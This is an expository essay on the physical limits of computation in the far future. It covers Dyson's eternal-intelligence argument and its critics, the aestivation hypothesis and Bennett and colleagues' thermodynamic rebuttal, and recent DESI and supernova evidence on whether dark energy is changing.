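Their strongest point about clocks is that a clock may fail to wake the society. If each sleep has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of never ending, the society will probably not survive more than a few trillion sleeps. To have a chance of surviving for ever, it would have to reduce the risk so quickly that the risks of all future sleeps added up to a finite number. It could make repairs while awake, but a finite amount of matter limits how many spare clocks it can build.

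Repairs alone could exhaust the store. Dyson calculated that an atom in a cold solid tunnels past its neighbours about once in 10⁶⁵ years, so over that time even rock flows like a liquid. Further cooling does not stop the tunnelling. Removing each bit of disorder takes at least the energy given by Landauer's bound, which is proportional to the background temperature. Unless the universe's expansion accelerates, that temperature falls no faster than 1/t, and the integral of 1/t over endless time is infinite. If damage continues at a steady rate, a computer made of solid parts would therefore use up any finite store on repairs, with or without a cosmological constant.

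The radiator has a related problem. Dyson's formula for the most heat that electrons can radiate assumes that the radiator is not much smaller than the wavelengths it emits. At 3 × 10⁻⁷ K, the last temperature in the table, the typical wavelength is about 50 kilometres. Krauss and Starkman point out that a radiator of fixed size would eventually emit almost nothing, because the thermal energy would be smaller than the gaps between its energy levels. A radiator that kept expanding could avoid this problem. However, they also calculate that each particle receives only a finite number of background photons over all future time, so the society eventually loses thermal contact with its surroundings.

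### A finite memory must erase or repeat itself

Reversible logic can make the energy used per step arbitrarily small, but Krauss and Starkman argue that this would not allow endless new computation, because a finite number of particles can store only a finite number of bits. A memory of M bits has 2ᴹ possible states, so a machine that receives no new information and erases nothing must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat everything that followed.

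A machine that erases old memories can keep receiving new information, but each erasure produces heat. This heat alone does not rule out Dyson's proposal, because the heat per erased bit can keep falling and the total can be finite. But the machine still has a limited number of possible thoughts. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* reaches the same conclusion about knowledge passed from one civilization to another, which must stop accumulating if there are finitely many possible messages.

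Krauss and Starkman argue more generally that endless erasure is impossible. Each erasure releases heat, which leaves the system with less energy. Infinitely many erasures from a finite store would therefore require infinitely many energy levels, packed ever closer together near the lowest one, and a finite object does not have these. For example, an electron confined to a line one micrometre long has a gap of 1.8 × 10⁻²⁵ joules between its two lowest levels. At temperatures far below a hundredth of a kelvin, it stays in the lowest level and can no longer process information.

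In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) accepted this argument for any device of fixed size. He called such systems "digital" because they store information in separate states with fixed energy gaps. His alternative was "analogue" life, which stores information in quantities that vary continuously. He took his example from Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*, in which a cloud of dust grains thinks using electric and magnetic forces.

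The cloud avoids freezing because it expands as it cools. The electrical energy between grains falls as 1/L, where L is the cloud's size, and the energy of the grains' motion falls in step with it. A grain's momentum therefore falls as 1/√L. The number of quantum states open to each grain is proportional to the cube of position range times momentum range, and so grows as

(L × L^(−1/2))³ = L^(3/2).

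As the cloud's size L grows, the gaps between the grains' energy levels shrink as 1/L², faster than the thermal energy, so the grains never settle into their lowest states. Each time the cloud doubles in size, every grain can in principle store another 1.5 bits.

An expanding memory also answers the objection about repetition, because the number of possible thoughts keeps growing. Dyson had already suggested one in 1979. The angle between two stars can record a number, and as the stars move apart, observers can measure the angle to more digits. The number of digits grows only as the logarithm of time, so the society could keep adding permanent memories, but ever more slowly.

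The labels "analogue" and "digital" partly obscure the disagreement, which is about whether the memory can keep growing in size. A digital code stored in the positions of the grains would benefit from this growth as much as an analogue one. In their article, Krauss and Starkman answer that life is digital in the long run. Krauss also told the *New York Times* that nobody knows whether anything like the cloud could exist (Overbye 2002, *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*).

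Dyson has the better argument about the number of states, since a fixed number of particles can have an unlimited number if they can spread out without limit. But this does not show that a cloud of particles could think. Nobody has explained how it would hold together, correct its errors or measure finer and finer differences as its signals weakened.

### What a cosmological constant changes

With a cosmological constant, the surroundings stop cooling at the horizon temperature. Each moment of thought then takes at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store can support only a finite number of moments. Dyson's schedule would reach this temperature after about 7 × 10⁹⁵ years and 3 × 10³⁹ moments. The remaining energy could support at most about twice that many more. No other schedule could get more than about 3 × 10⁵⁰ moments from the same store.

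The horizon's radiation cannot make up the shortage. Noyes and Lindesay (2005), in *Scientific Eschatology*, suggest that a civilization could focus this radiation on a boiler, heat it above the horizon's temperature and run an engine from it forever. This would violate the second law, because focusing heat radiation cannot make anything hotter than the source. Krauss and Starkman add that keeping a body colder than the horizon would take more free energy than an engine could gain from the temperature difference.

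The expanding memory fails too, because a cloud cannot work as one system once its parts are beyond each other's horizons. The stars whose angles would have stored the archive also disappear from view. Noyes and Lindesay argue that the horizon's finite entropy limits how much information any memory inside it can store, whether analogue or digital. The horizon would also end the communication between galaxies that Dyson hoped to maintain. He had calculated that two societies could exchange an unlimited number of messages using about 10⁹ watt-years of energy, if neither ever moved out of the other's reach.

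By 2002, according to Overbye, Dyson agreed that life could not last forever in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating. He still defended his argument for the case in which the expansion does not accelerate.

Accelerating expansion does not by itself rule out endless computation on a finite store of energy. Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, considered dark energy that weakens over time. They describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 for a cosmological constant. If w is constant and between −1 and −⅓, the expansion still accelerates, but the horizon temperature falls as 1/t. This is faster than Dyson's schedule requires, so a finite store could again support unlimited subjective time.

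Freese and Kinney also offer a speculative answer to the argument from energy levels. The size of the horizon sets the lowest energy a quantum wave can have, so lower levels become available as the horizon grows. But a computer of fixed size could not use them, so this answer works only for a system that keeps growing, as Dyson's does. Steady damage would still destroy a solid machine, because the integral of 1/t is infinite. Freese and Kinney conclude that memory stays finite while the expansion accelerates, since new matter to build it is out of reach. Life might then continue forever, but no individual could keep all its memories.

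## Whether to compute now or wait for a colder universe

With a cosmological constant, no finite store of energy can support endless computation. But Landauer's bound will fall by a factor of about 10³⁰ as the sky cools to the horizon temperature. A civilization that wants as much computation as possible must therefore decide whether to use its energy now or wait until the sky is cold. Sandberg and colleagues argued in 2017 that it should wait, and Bennett and colleagues replied in 2019 that it has no reason to. They disagree about where the entropy from erased bits has to go.

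### The case for sleeping

Some animals *aestivate*, or sleep through the hot months. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilizations do the same on a cosmic scale, and call this the *aestivation hypothesis*. They offer it as an answer to Fermi's question of why we see no sign of aliens, even though many civilizations could have arisen long before ours. An early civilization would expand quickly, secure its matter and then do almost nothing for hundreds of billions of years.

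Suppose all the entropy from erased bits must go into the sky. One joule of work can then erase 3.8 × 10²² bits at today's 2.725 K, and 4.8 × 10⁵² bits at the final temperature of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The mass-energy of the Earth, used at that final temperature, would erase about a hundred times as many bits as the mass-energy of the whole observable universe would if used today.

The final temperature also tells the sleepers when to wake. If the sky cooled for ever, it would always pay to wait a little longer, and nobody would ever compute anything. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The horizon temperature removes it, because waiting gains nothing after about 1.2 × 10¹² years. A civilization might reasonably wake sooner, at 10⁻⁸ K, where quantum tunnelling replaces heat as the main threat to stored bits. The sky will reach that temperature in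 about 340 billion years, and each joule will then erase 270 million times as many bits as it does now. (Sandberg and colleagues give 270 billion years, which fits today's faster rate of expansion.)

A wait of 340 billion years is short compared with the lifetime of matter, but starting even a little early reduces how much can be computed, because the sky's temperature halves about every 12 billion years. Energy used 12 billion years too soon erases half as many bits as it could have, and energy used 120 billion years too soon erases about a thousandth as many. Nearly all the erasures therefore come from the energy left at the end of the wait.

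Impatience need not be an obstacle, because a civilization that is switched off does not experience the wait. Sandberg and colleagues add that a mature civilization would have little left to learn from the present universe and would have reduced the risks to its survival. Those risks would have to be very low, because in the long run the number of bits per joule grows by only one part in 17.5 billion a year. If the yearly chance of losing the whole store is higher than that, whether through theft, war or the failure of the timer meant to wake the civilization, waiting lowers the expected amount of computation. Sandberg and colleagues propose leaving automatic guards behind, and cite a proof that a system has some chance of lasting forever if it keeps adding backup copies, even slowly. The guards would need matter and energy, but very little compared with what they protect.

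### A store that gives work but takes no entropy

Bennett and colleagues began by asking Sandberg whether they had understood the argument, and he confirmed that their summary was fair. The 2017 paper has no detailed model, so they built one with four parts:

- **A memory tape.** Its bits start as zeros. Errors in the civilization's computations gradually randomise them, and someone must then reset them.
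- **A store of work.** It can supply a large, finite amount of work but has almost no room for entropy. Such a store might have only a handful of possible states, separated by enormous gaps in energy.
- **The sky.** It is a bath that accepts any amount of heat, at a temperature T that falls on a fixed schedule.
- **An erasing machine.** It uses work to pump entropy out of the tape, and has too few states of its own to keep any.

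Neither the energy store nor the machine can hold the entropy of the erased bits, so it must go into the sky. The store must supply the work that Landauer's bound requires at temperature T. The same store can therefore erase more bits when T is lower, as the 2017 paper concludes.

Real stores of energy have enormous numbers of possible states. A tank of hydrogen, a cold planet and a pair of rocks at different temperatures all have less entropy than they could have at the same energy, so each can take in entropy from a computer's memory. Bennett and colleagues say the 2017 paper confuses energy with free energy. Their stronger criticism is that it treats the sky as the only place to put entropy, when the universe is full of objects far from equilibrium.

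Sandberg and colleagues partly anticipated this. They mention that a store of aligned spins could absorb entropy in place of a heat bath, but expect that making one would take work "unless it can be found naturally untapped". Bennett and colleagues in effect reply that untapped stores are everywhere.

### Erasing now without losing later erasures

One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any sky temperature. A short calculation shows that using negentropy today need not reduce what the same matter can do later. If it did, the fixed ratio would not settle whether to compute now or wait.

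Take a reservoir with energy U and entropy S, whose entropy could rise to S_max at that energy. If the civilization leaves it untouched until the sky has cooled to T, and little energy or entropy remains in it at the end, it can erase

(U/T − S)/(k ln 2)

bits. Now suppose that the civilization first erases bits into the reservoir until it has thermalised, and only then waits. The early stage erases (S_max − S)/(k ln 2) bits and leaves the energy unchanged. The late stage erases (U/T − S_max)/(k ln 2). The two add up to exactly the number above. S_max cancels, so the civilization has done some of its computing billions of years sooner and lost nothing.

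In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson compares the situation to a savings account with no "penalty for early withdrawal". He advises civilizations to start computing at once but run slowly, because a slower machine produces less entropy per step. They would also want to stay active to watch for attackers.

The calculation also shows that nearly all the erasure comes after the wait, which the reply does not stress. The two blocks in the earlier example each have a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kelvin and start at 400 K and 100 K. Running an engine between them erases 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits and leaves both at 250 K. If they keep their heat until the sky is at 0.0027 K, a thousandth of its present temperature, that heat can be used to erase another 1.9 × 10³¹ bits. The early stage contributes only about 2.4 of every million bits erased, and its share would be smaller still if the blocks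 kept their heat until the sky reached the horizon temperature.

Early erasure therefore takes nothing away from later computation, but for a store like this it is also a very small part of the total. The reply removes the reason to sleep in the meantime, but not the benefit of keeping the energy, which the factor of 10³⁰ described. A civilization that took both papers seriously would compute now with whatever negentropy it could use internally and keep the heat.

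Bennett and colleagues say that waiting becomes worthwhile only when two conditions hold. The civilization must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop every process that creates entropy, both within the matter and between the matter and the sky. It must also have used that matter until all of it has thermalised together. Until then, it does better to keep using the matter than to wait. They say the same of any project that uses up negentropy, such as rearranging galaxies as art.

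### The greedy and patient strategies

Once everything has thermalised, the only remaining source of work is the temperature difference between the warm reservoir and the cooling sky, so the timing of computation matters a great deal.

Let the reservoir have constant heat capacity C and temperature T_R, and let the sky be at a lower temperature T. When the reservoir cools by a small amount dT_R, it gives up heat C dT_R, and a perfect engine turns the fraction 1 − T/T_R of this into work. Adding up the work until the reservoir reaches the sky's temperature gives

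W = C[T_R − T − T ln(T_R/T)].

Dividing this by Landauer's bound gives the number of erased bits, the same formula as for the litre of hot water beside a lake:

N = C[T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]/(k ln 2).

When the sky is much colder than the reservoir, the first term dominates and N is proportional to 1/T, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed.

A *greedy* civilization uses every temperature difference as soon as it appears, while a *patient* one insulates its reservoir and runs the engine once, at the end. The table compares them for a reservoir that has a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kelvin and starts at the sky's present temperature. The sky then cools a thousandfold over about 120 billion years.

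| When the engine runs | Number of runs | Total bits erased |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Each time the sky has cooled tenfold | 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Roughly each time the sky's temperature halves | 10 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Each time it falls by about 7 per cent | 100 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Each time it falls by about 0.7 per cent | 1,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Continuously | Unlimited | 0 |

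A civilization that computes each time the sky cools slightly erases very few bits in total, because heat does almost no work when it flows between bodies at nearly the same temperature. If the sky cools by a small amount ΔT between runs, each run erases a number of bits proportional to (ΔT)². Making the steps ten times smaller gives ten times as many runs, but each erases only a hundredth as much, so the total falls to a tenth. The reservoir cools along with the sky, so no large temperature difference is left to use later.

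If the reservoir starts warmer than the sky, the greedy civilization does get something from its first run. The same reservoir at 300 K would erase 1.1 × 10²⁸ bits into today's sky, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁸ into a sky at the horizon temperature if the reservoir's heat capacity stayed constant and nothing leaked. So Bennett and colleagues accept the whole aestivation argument for this last stage and deny only that the universe has reached it.

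### Enclosing part of the sky

A civilization with a warm, thermalised reservoir might postpone even that stage by building a large insulated box that contains only background radiation. The radiation in the box no longer stretches as space expands, and it counts as a reservoir because the civilization controls it. An engine can run between the warm reservoir and the cooler box, with the entropy from erased bits going into the box. When the two have reached the same temperature and the sky has cooled further, the civilization can build another box.

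This strategy improves on the greedy one because it keeps all the heat in the box, where it is still there when the sky is colder, instead of losing it to the open sky. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization can continue this way for as long as it can find more matter for boxes. Even matter that has already thermalised would then be useful as insulation.

The boxes would have to be huge. At 2.7 K, the radiation in a cubic metre has a heat capacity of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per kelvin. A box would need sides of about 25 kilometres to match a reservoir with a heat capacity of one joule per kelvin, which is that of about a quarter of a gram of water.

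Sandberg and colleagues consider wrapping a galaxy in a balloon one carbon atom thick, though to keep gas from escaping rather than to insulate it. With a radius of 65,000 light-years, the balloon would weigh as much as 1.8 million Suns. The background radiation inside it today has the mass-energy of about 230 Suns. A civilization that could turn matter entirely into energy would therefore get about 8,000 times as much energy from the balloon as from the radiation, and a real insulator would have to be far thicker. The scheme does not break any physical law, because the walls are not used up, but it adds little for such a civilization and is more useful to one that has matter it cannot convert into energy.

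### How far the idealised models hold

The formula for N assumes a constant heat capacity, but the heat capacity of real materials falls towards zero near absolute zero. In an electrically insulating crystal it falls as the cube of the temperature. The crystal's energy is then C_R T_R/4, where C_R is its heat capacity at the starting temperature T_R. For a very cold sky, the number of bits becomes

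N = C_R T_R/(4kT ln 2).

This is a quarter of what the original formula gives. It is still proportional to 1/T, so waiting for a colder universe is still better by about the same factor.

Leaks are a more serious problem. Early erasure costs nothing only if the reservoir keeps its heat until the sky is cold. Suppose that a civilization burns fuel with energy U, uses the work to erase bits, and stores the resulting heat in a reservoir at temperature T_R. It erases about U/(kT_R ln 2) bits. If a fraction f of the heat then leaks into the sky before the sky has cooled to T, the civilization loses fU/(kT ln 2) later erasures. Loss and gain are equal when

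f = T/T_R.

For a reservoir at 2.7 K and a final sky at 10⁻⁸ K, this is one part in 270 million. If more than that leaks in 340 billion years, the civilization would have done better to leave the fuel unused, since cold hydrogen has no heat to lose. Bennett and colleagues say they have not addressed the limits of insulation. They also suggest, not very seriously, that dark matter could be mass that some civilization has stored, because it hardly interacts with anything and so gains little entropy.

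The leak is a reason to wait only if the fuel would last unused. Sunlight that nobody catches is lost anyway, so a civilization gives up nothing by computing with it now, however poor its insulation.

Both sides also treat the sky as an infinite heat bath, which it may not be. At 10⁻⁸ K, a cube 370 kilometres across will contain only about one background photon, and each square metre of a large radiator will take more than five years to shed the heat from erasing one bit. Bennett and colleagues warn that a finite bath could undermine both the original argument and their own rebuttal. They add that it is not certain that photons are massless. Experiments allow a mass of up to 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts, which would change how the radiation behaves below about 10⁻¹⁴ K, a temperature far warmer than that needed for a gain of 10³⁰.

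The reply's models omit gravity, and including it strengthens the case against sleeping, at least in principle. Two black holes of 10 solar masses each have a combined entropy of 2.1 × 10⁷⁹ k. If they merged without losing mass, the new hole would have twice that entropy. A civilization that could somehow control the merger could use the increase to erase up to 3 × 10⁷⁹ more bits, without waiting for the universe to cool. Its matter would not be fully thermalised until no such mergers remained. But nobody has a design for using this capacity, and real mergers radiate some of the mass away as gravitational waves.

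Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković do not appear to have published a reply to the critique. In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future (with Anders Sandberg)* (2024), Sandberg still said that an erased bit ends up as heat in the wider universe. He also said that a blank memory can take in unwanted bits without using energy until it is full. Bennett and colleagues make a similar point about reservoirs in general.

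### What it costs to let stars burn

Every star is now turning concentrated energy into faint, scattered light, and nobody is erasing any bits with it. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules each second. How many erasures that represents depends on when and where a civilization would have released the heat:

| Where the heat would go | Temperature | Bits per second of sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| A shell around the Sun, wider than the Earth's orbit | 300 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |
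| Today's sky | 2.725 K | 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ |
| The sky in about 340 billion years | 10⁻⁸ K | 4 × 10⁵⁷ |
| The sky at the horizon temperature | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 1.8 × 10⁷⁹ |

The shell in the top row would need a radius about 1.7 times that of the Earth's orbit. A shell at 3 K, which would come close to the figure for today's sky, would need a radius of about half a light-year to radiate all the Sun's power. The last two rows also assume that someone can store the energy for that long.

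Sandberg and colleagues regard this loss as minor. Over its whole life the Sun will radiate away 1.35 × 10²⁷ kilograms, or 0.07 per cent of its mass. A civilization that can convert matter completely into energy would still have the other 99.93 per cent. They acknowledge that if fusion wasted a large share of a star's mass, sleepers would have to put the stars out or enclose them before sleeping, and astronomers would have noticed.

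Their answer depends entirely on converting mass completely into energy. If fusion is the best available source, a star like the Sun uses up its accessible fuel in about 10 billion years, less time than the sky takes to cool by half. By the time a waiting civilization resumed activity, only the smallest stars, which last for trillions of years, would still have much fuel left.

Even with total conversion, a loss of 0.07 per cent is large in absolute terms. It comes to 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules, enough to erase about 6 × 10⁹⁶ bits at the horizon temperature. A commenter in a forum thread on the 2017 paper by Sandberg and colleagues objected that such losses are "still astronomical" and should lead to visible engineering. The paper itself says that leaving a loss alone makes sense only if preventing it would use more resources than the loss itself. By that test, a civilisation saving energy for later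 should stop its stars from burning, since lifting all the Sun's matter out of its own gravity would take at most about 7 × 10⁴¹ joules, or roughly 1 per cent of what the Sun has still to radiate.

Some other losses would also take few resources to prevent. About 2.5 per cent of the matter that forms stars ends up in stellar black holes, where it can no longer be used as building material. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization could prevent this by scattering about a hundred-thousandth of a solar mass of dust a year through a galaxy's gas clouds, so that the clouds break up into smaller stars. Galaxies would then have noticeably fewer of the heaviest, blue-white stars. By contrast, steering galaxies apart to prevent collisions would use about 3.5 per cent of their mass. Since more than 95 per cent of a galaxy is dark matter, steering could use up nearly all the ordinary matter,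 and would be worthwhile only for a civilization that valued the dark matter as well.

A member of the 2017 team raised the same difficulty in *Hidden universal expansion*, arguing that even dormant civilizations should have machines that gather gas and keep stars from drifting out of galaxies. Astronomers have seen no such activity, which counts against the aestivation hypothesis as an explanation for the missing aliens, whether or not its thermodynamics is right. A civilization that followed Bennett and colleagues' advice would be hard to detect by its waste heat because it would keep that heat, but the stars in its territory would have gone out.

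### Control before delay

The expansion of space puts far more mass out of reach than the stars radiate away as light. A signal sent now can never get past the event horizon, which is 16.7 billion light-years away. Measured in today's distances, the radius of the reachable region shrinks by one light-year every year, so the region loses about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its volume a year. With that volume go some 4 × 10¹² solar masses of matter, about as much as three galaxies like the Milky Way with their dark matter. By comparison, the Sun loses less than 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its mass a year as light.

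Reachable matter is thus disappearing about three times as fast as the cooling sky raises the value of each joule, so a civilization that stayed at home to wait for the cold would lose more than it gained. Sandberg and colleagues instead propose expanding before sleeping. They estimate that a civilization spreading at nearly the speed of light could send back enough matter to multiply the mass of its home supercluster about 2,700 times. If it could not use diffuse gas and dark matter to power the journey, the yield would be about a hundred times smaller. Both papers therefore support first taking control of as much matter as possible and preventing its negentropy from being wasted. Whether the civilization then sleeps or computes slowly makes much less difference to the total amount of computation.

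Sandberg later described the same priorities to 80,000 Hours. He said that stars are already consuming the deuterium made in the Big Bang and other clusters of galaxies are moving out of reach, but that these losses are slow enough not to be very urgent.

In a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", Nick Bostrom argued that every year in which stars burn unused loses an enormous number of possible future lives. Yet he concluded that people who care about those lives should worry mainly about survival and only secondarily about speed, because a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Expansion takes about 56 million years to carry away 1 per cent of the reachable matter. For a civilization that values its future in proportion to the matter it can reach, a delay of that length is roughly as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction.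 If only the Sun's mass-energy mattered, letting the Sun burn for its whole lifetime would be as bad as an increase of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Sandberg and colleagues say that the prospect of a cold, productive future strengthens Bostrom's argument because it raises the stakes. It does raise them relative to anything people might enjoy today. But a factor of 10³⁰ multiplies the value of surviving and the value of each lost galaxy equally, so it doesn't change how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk.

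## Whether the final equilibrium will arrive and last

The horizon temperature, the limit on the horizon's entropy and the date after which waiting brings no further benefit all depend on the assumption that dark energy keeps its present density forever. Since 2024, surveys of galaxies and exploding stars have given some evidence that the density is changing. If it is, the universe may never settle into de Sitter space. Some physicists argue that even if it does settle, a chance event would eventually end the equilibrium.

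### What the DESI survey measured

For its first 380,000 years the universe was full of hot gas, and sound waves travelled through it. The waves stopped when atoms formed, leaving matter slightly denser at a certain distance from where each wave began. The expansion of the universe has since stretched that distance to about 480 million light-years. Pairs of galaxies are a little more common at that separation than at slightly shorter or longer ones, so astronomers can use it as a ruler. The angle it spans on the sky gives the distance to the galaxies, and its length along the line of sight gives the expansion rate when their light set out.

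*DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) measured this ruler with more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, using three years of data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) on a telescope in Arizona. Taken alone, the distances fit a cosmological constant well. But under that assumption, they imply that matter makes up 29.8 per cent of today's energy density, whereas the cosmic background radiation implies 31.7 per cent. The overall mismatch between the two datasets is 2.3σ, which chance would produce about one time in 50.

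Letting dark energy change removes the mismatch. The usual test lets w, dark energy's ratio of pressure to density, vary with the scale factor a:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a).

A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0, so w stays at −1. Dark energy's density falls as space expands if w is above −1 and rises if w is below −1. A changing w fits the combined DESI and background radiation data better than a cosmological constant does, at a significance of 3.1σ.

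Type Ia supernovae add information about the last few billion years, where DESI's ruler is least precise. These exploding stars have nearly the same brightness after some corrections, so a fainter one is farther away. In 2025 the strength of the case depended heavily on which collection of supernovae was added:

| Supernovae added to DESI and the background radiation | Preference for change in 2025 | After later revisions |
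|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1σ | – |
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey, five years | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |
| Unite (Pantheon+ and Dark Energy Survey merged) | – | 3.3σ |

If the error estimates are right, a true constant would give a 4.2σ preference about one time in 37,000, and a 3.3σ preference about one time in 1,000. Physicists usually ask for 5σ, or about one in 1.7 million, before announcing a discovery.

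### What the new supernova analyses changed

The largest revision came from the Dark Energy Survey's own team. In *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025) recalibrated the brightness measurements and replaced an approximate formula for dust with the exact one. These changes reduced the preference for evolving dark energy from 4.2σ to 3.2σ, although the supernova results themselves moved by less than 0.2σ. The combined figure fell much further because it depends on where several long, narrow ranges of allowed values cross, and a small shift in one can move the crossing point a long way.

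The other two collections changed because astronomers re-estimated the masses of the galaxies in which the supernovae exploded. A supernova's brightness varies slightly with the mass of its galaxy. The correction weakened the case from Union3 and strengthened the case from Pantheon+. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) lists the three revised values, which are based on slightly different sets of background radiation data.

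*Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) then merged two of the collections into a single set of 2,884 supernovae, all processed in the same way. Combined with data from DESI, from an earlier galaxy survey and from the background radiation, this set gives w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60, at a significance of 3.3σ. That is lower than the highest earlier figure, but most of the disagreement between the collections has also disappeared.

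The 3.3σ preference for changing dark energy is weaker than it sounds. Camilleri and colleagues also calculated how probable the data are under each theory, averaged over all the parameter values the theory allows. By that measure, changing dark energy is favored over a constant by only about 1.6 to 1. Its best-fitting values make the data about 900 times as probable as a constant does. But the theory allowed w₀ to lie anywhere from −3 to −0.4 and wₐ anywhere from −3 to 2, an area about 650 times larger than the region that fits the data well, and the poorly fitting values lower the average. Halving both ranges would raise the odds to about 6 to 1. No current theory of dark energy is good enough to establish which ranges are right.

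### Heymans and Efstathiou

In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, said she was "very convinced" by the DESI result, citing the team's experience and the telescope's quality. She also considers the standard model unsatisfactory because it doesn't explain why dark energy exists. In response to the claimed odds of 50,000 to 1 against a fluke, George Efstathiou, a cosmologist at Cambridge, said, "I'm more confident than that that their interpretation is wrong."

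The first of the two parts of Efstathiou's technical case concerns supernovae. Nearby supernovae, which many older telescopes observed, are compared with distant ones, and the brightness measurements of the two groups must be consistent to about 1 per cent. He found that supernovae common to two collections differed by about 4 per cent between the near and far groups. The Dark Energy Survey team traced the difference to better models of galaxies and to corrections for supernovae too faint to detect. That explanation is reasonable, but the result still depends heavily on the nearby group. When Camilleri and colleagues removed the 687 nearest supernovae from the merged set, their best fit moved by about 2σ.

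The second part leaves supernovae out. *Baryon Acoustic Oscillations from a Different Angle* (Efstathiou, 2025) combines DESI's two distance measurements into one quantity that the standard model predicts almost exactly and another that depends on the density of matter. Between DESI's first and second sets of results, the first quantity moved closer to the prediction, while the one that depends on matter density stayed about 2σ away. Efstathiou also found that w was −0.996 ± 0.046 when the universe was two thirds of its present size, very close to the value of −1 for a cosmological constant.

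This last number supports his case less than it seems to. In the fit that best matches the DESI and background radiation data, w rises through −1 at almost exactly that time, so a measurement there can't distinguish a constant from a changing w. Efstathiou's stronger argument is that the whole dispute comes down to a modest mismatch in the density of matter. Changing dark energy would explain the mismatch, but so might a slight curvature of space, which Camilleri and colleagues find preferred at 2.6σ, or an undetected error in one of the surveys. Efstathiou still calls DESI's claim tentative in *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026).

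*Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) treats the 3.1σ result without supernovae as the most robust one, which seems right because that result avoids the calibration problem. The result doesn't justify Heymans's conviction, but Efstathiou's analysis doesn't justify odds of more than 50,000 to 1 on the other side either. A cosmological constant is still the best single guess, though a less safe one than it was in 2023.

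More data may settle the matter. The Dark Energy Survey's final results also do not perfectly fit the standard model, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). DESI has not yet replaced its 2025 distances. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) is an interim analysis, released before DESI's own study of the full clustering pattern in its three-year data. In June, *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) still listed the release of those data as in preparation.

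In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul made the more radical claim that the expansion is not accelerating at all. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls this a false alarm, and Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reports the same conclusion.

### How far the measurements reach into the future

With the values Camilleri and colleagues found, the density of dark energy rose until about 3.5 billion years ago and has since fallen by 5 per cent. If the same formula holds in the future, the expansion would stop accelerating in about 10 billion years, when distances between galaxies are 1.8 times what they are now. Dark energy would be less dense than matter by the time those distances are six times what they are now.

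There is little reason to trust this extrapolation. Astronomers chose the formula, a straight line, because it matches many theories over the period they can observe. Extended far enough, it gives w values that no known form of dark energy could have. After a fall of 5 per cent, the density could still go to zero, level off or become negative, and these outcomes lead to very different limits on computation.

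| Future | Coldest surroundings | Effect on computation |
|---|---|---|
| True constant | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K | At most about 5 × 10¹²¹ further erasures within one horizon |
| Density levels off at 1 per cent of today's | 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ K | Ten times as many erasures per joule, and a horizon with 100 times the entropy |
| Density fades to zero | No minimum | No fixed limit on erasures per joule |
| Collapse in about 20 billion years | Sky stays above 1.4 K | Less than twice today's erasures per joule into the sky |
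| Density grows | Depends on the rate of growth | All structures torn apart after a finite time |
| Vacuum decay | Any of the above until it happens | Everything ends without warning |

### If dark energy fades

The second row of the table follows from the horizon formulas because the expansion rate is proportional to the square root of the density. Even a small leftover density therefore sets a limit, but that limit could be far looser than the one implied by today's density.

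If no dark energy remains and the expansion permanently stops accelerating, there is no event horizon and no lowest temperature. Freeman Dyson's plan for endless computation then becomes relevant again, as do the objections about failing clocks, steady damage and finite memory.

Galaxies that are now moving out of reach would also become reachable again. A civilization would then lose its main reason to expand quickly, although the stars in those galaxies would still burn their fuel in the meantime.

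However, cooling would take much longer without a cosmological constant. With one, the sky reaches 10⁻⁸ K in about 340 billion years. In a universe that contained only matter, it would take about 5 × 10²² years, and by then most galaxies would have ejected their stars. Light from stars and decaying matter would also warm the background. A civilization that wanted a cold sky would have to hold its matter together for a hundred billion times as long as Sandberg and colleagues assumed, and the sky would never settle at a final temperature that marked the end of the wait.

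### If the universe collapses

In *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye model a universe that eventually collapses. In their model, dark energy has two parts: a very light field whose positive energy is slowly falling, and a negative cosmological constant. The sum is positive today. As the field loses energy, the negative constant outweighs it, and the expansion halts and reverses. With the values that best fit the survey data, the universe lasts about 33 billion years in all. It reaches its greatest size about 11 billion years from now and ends about 9 billion years after that.

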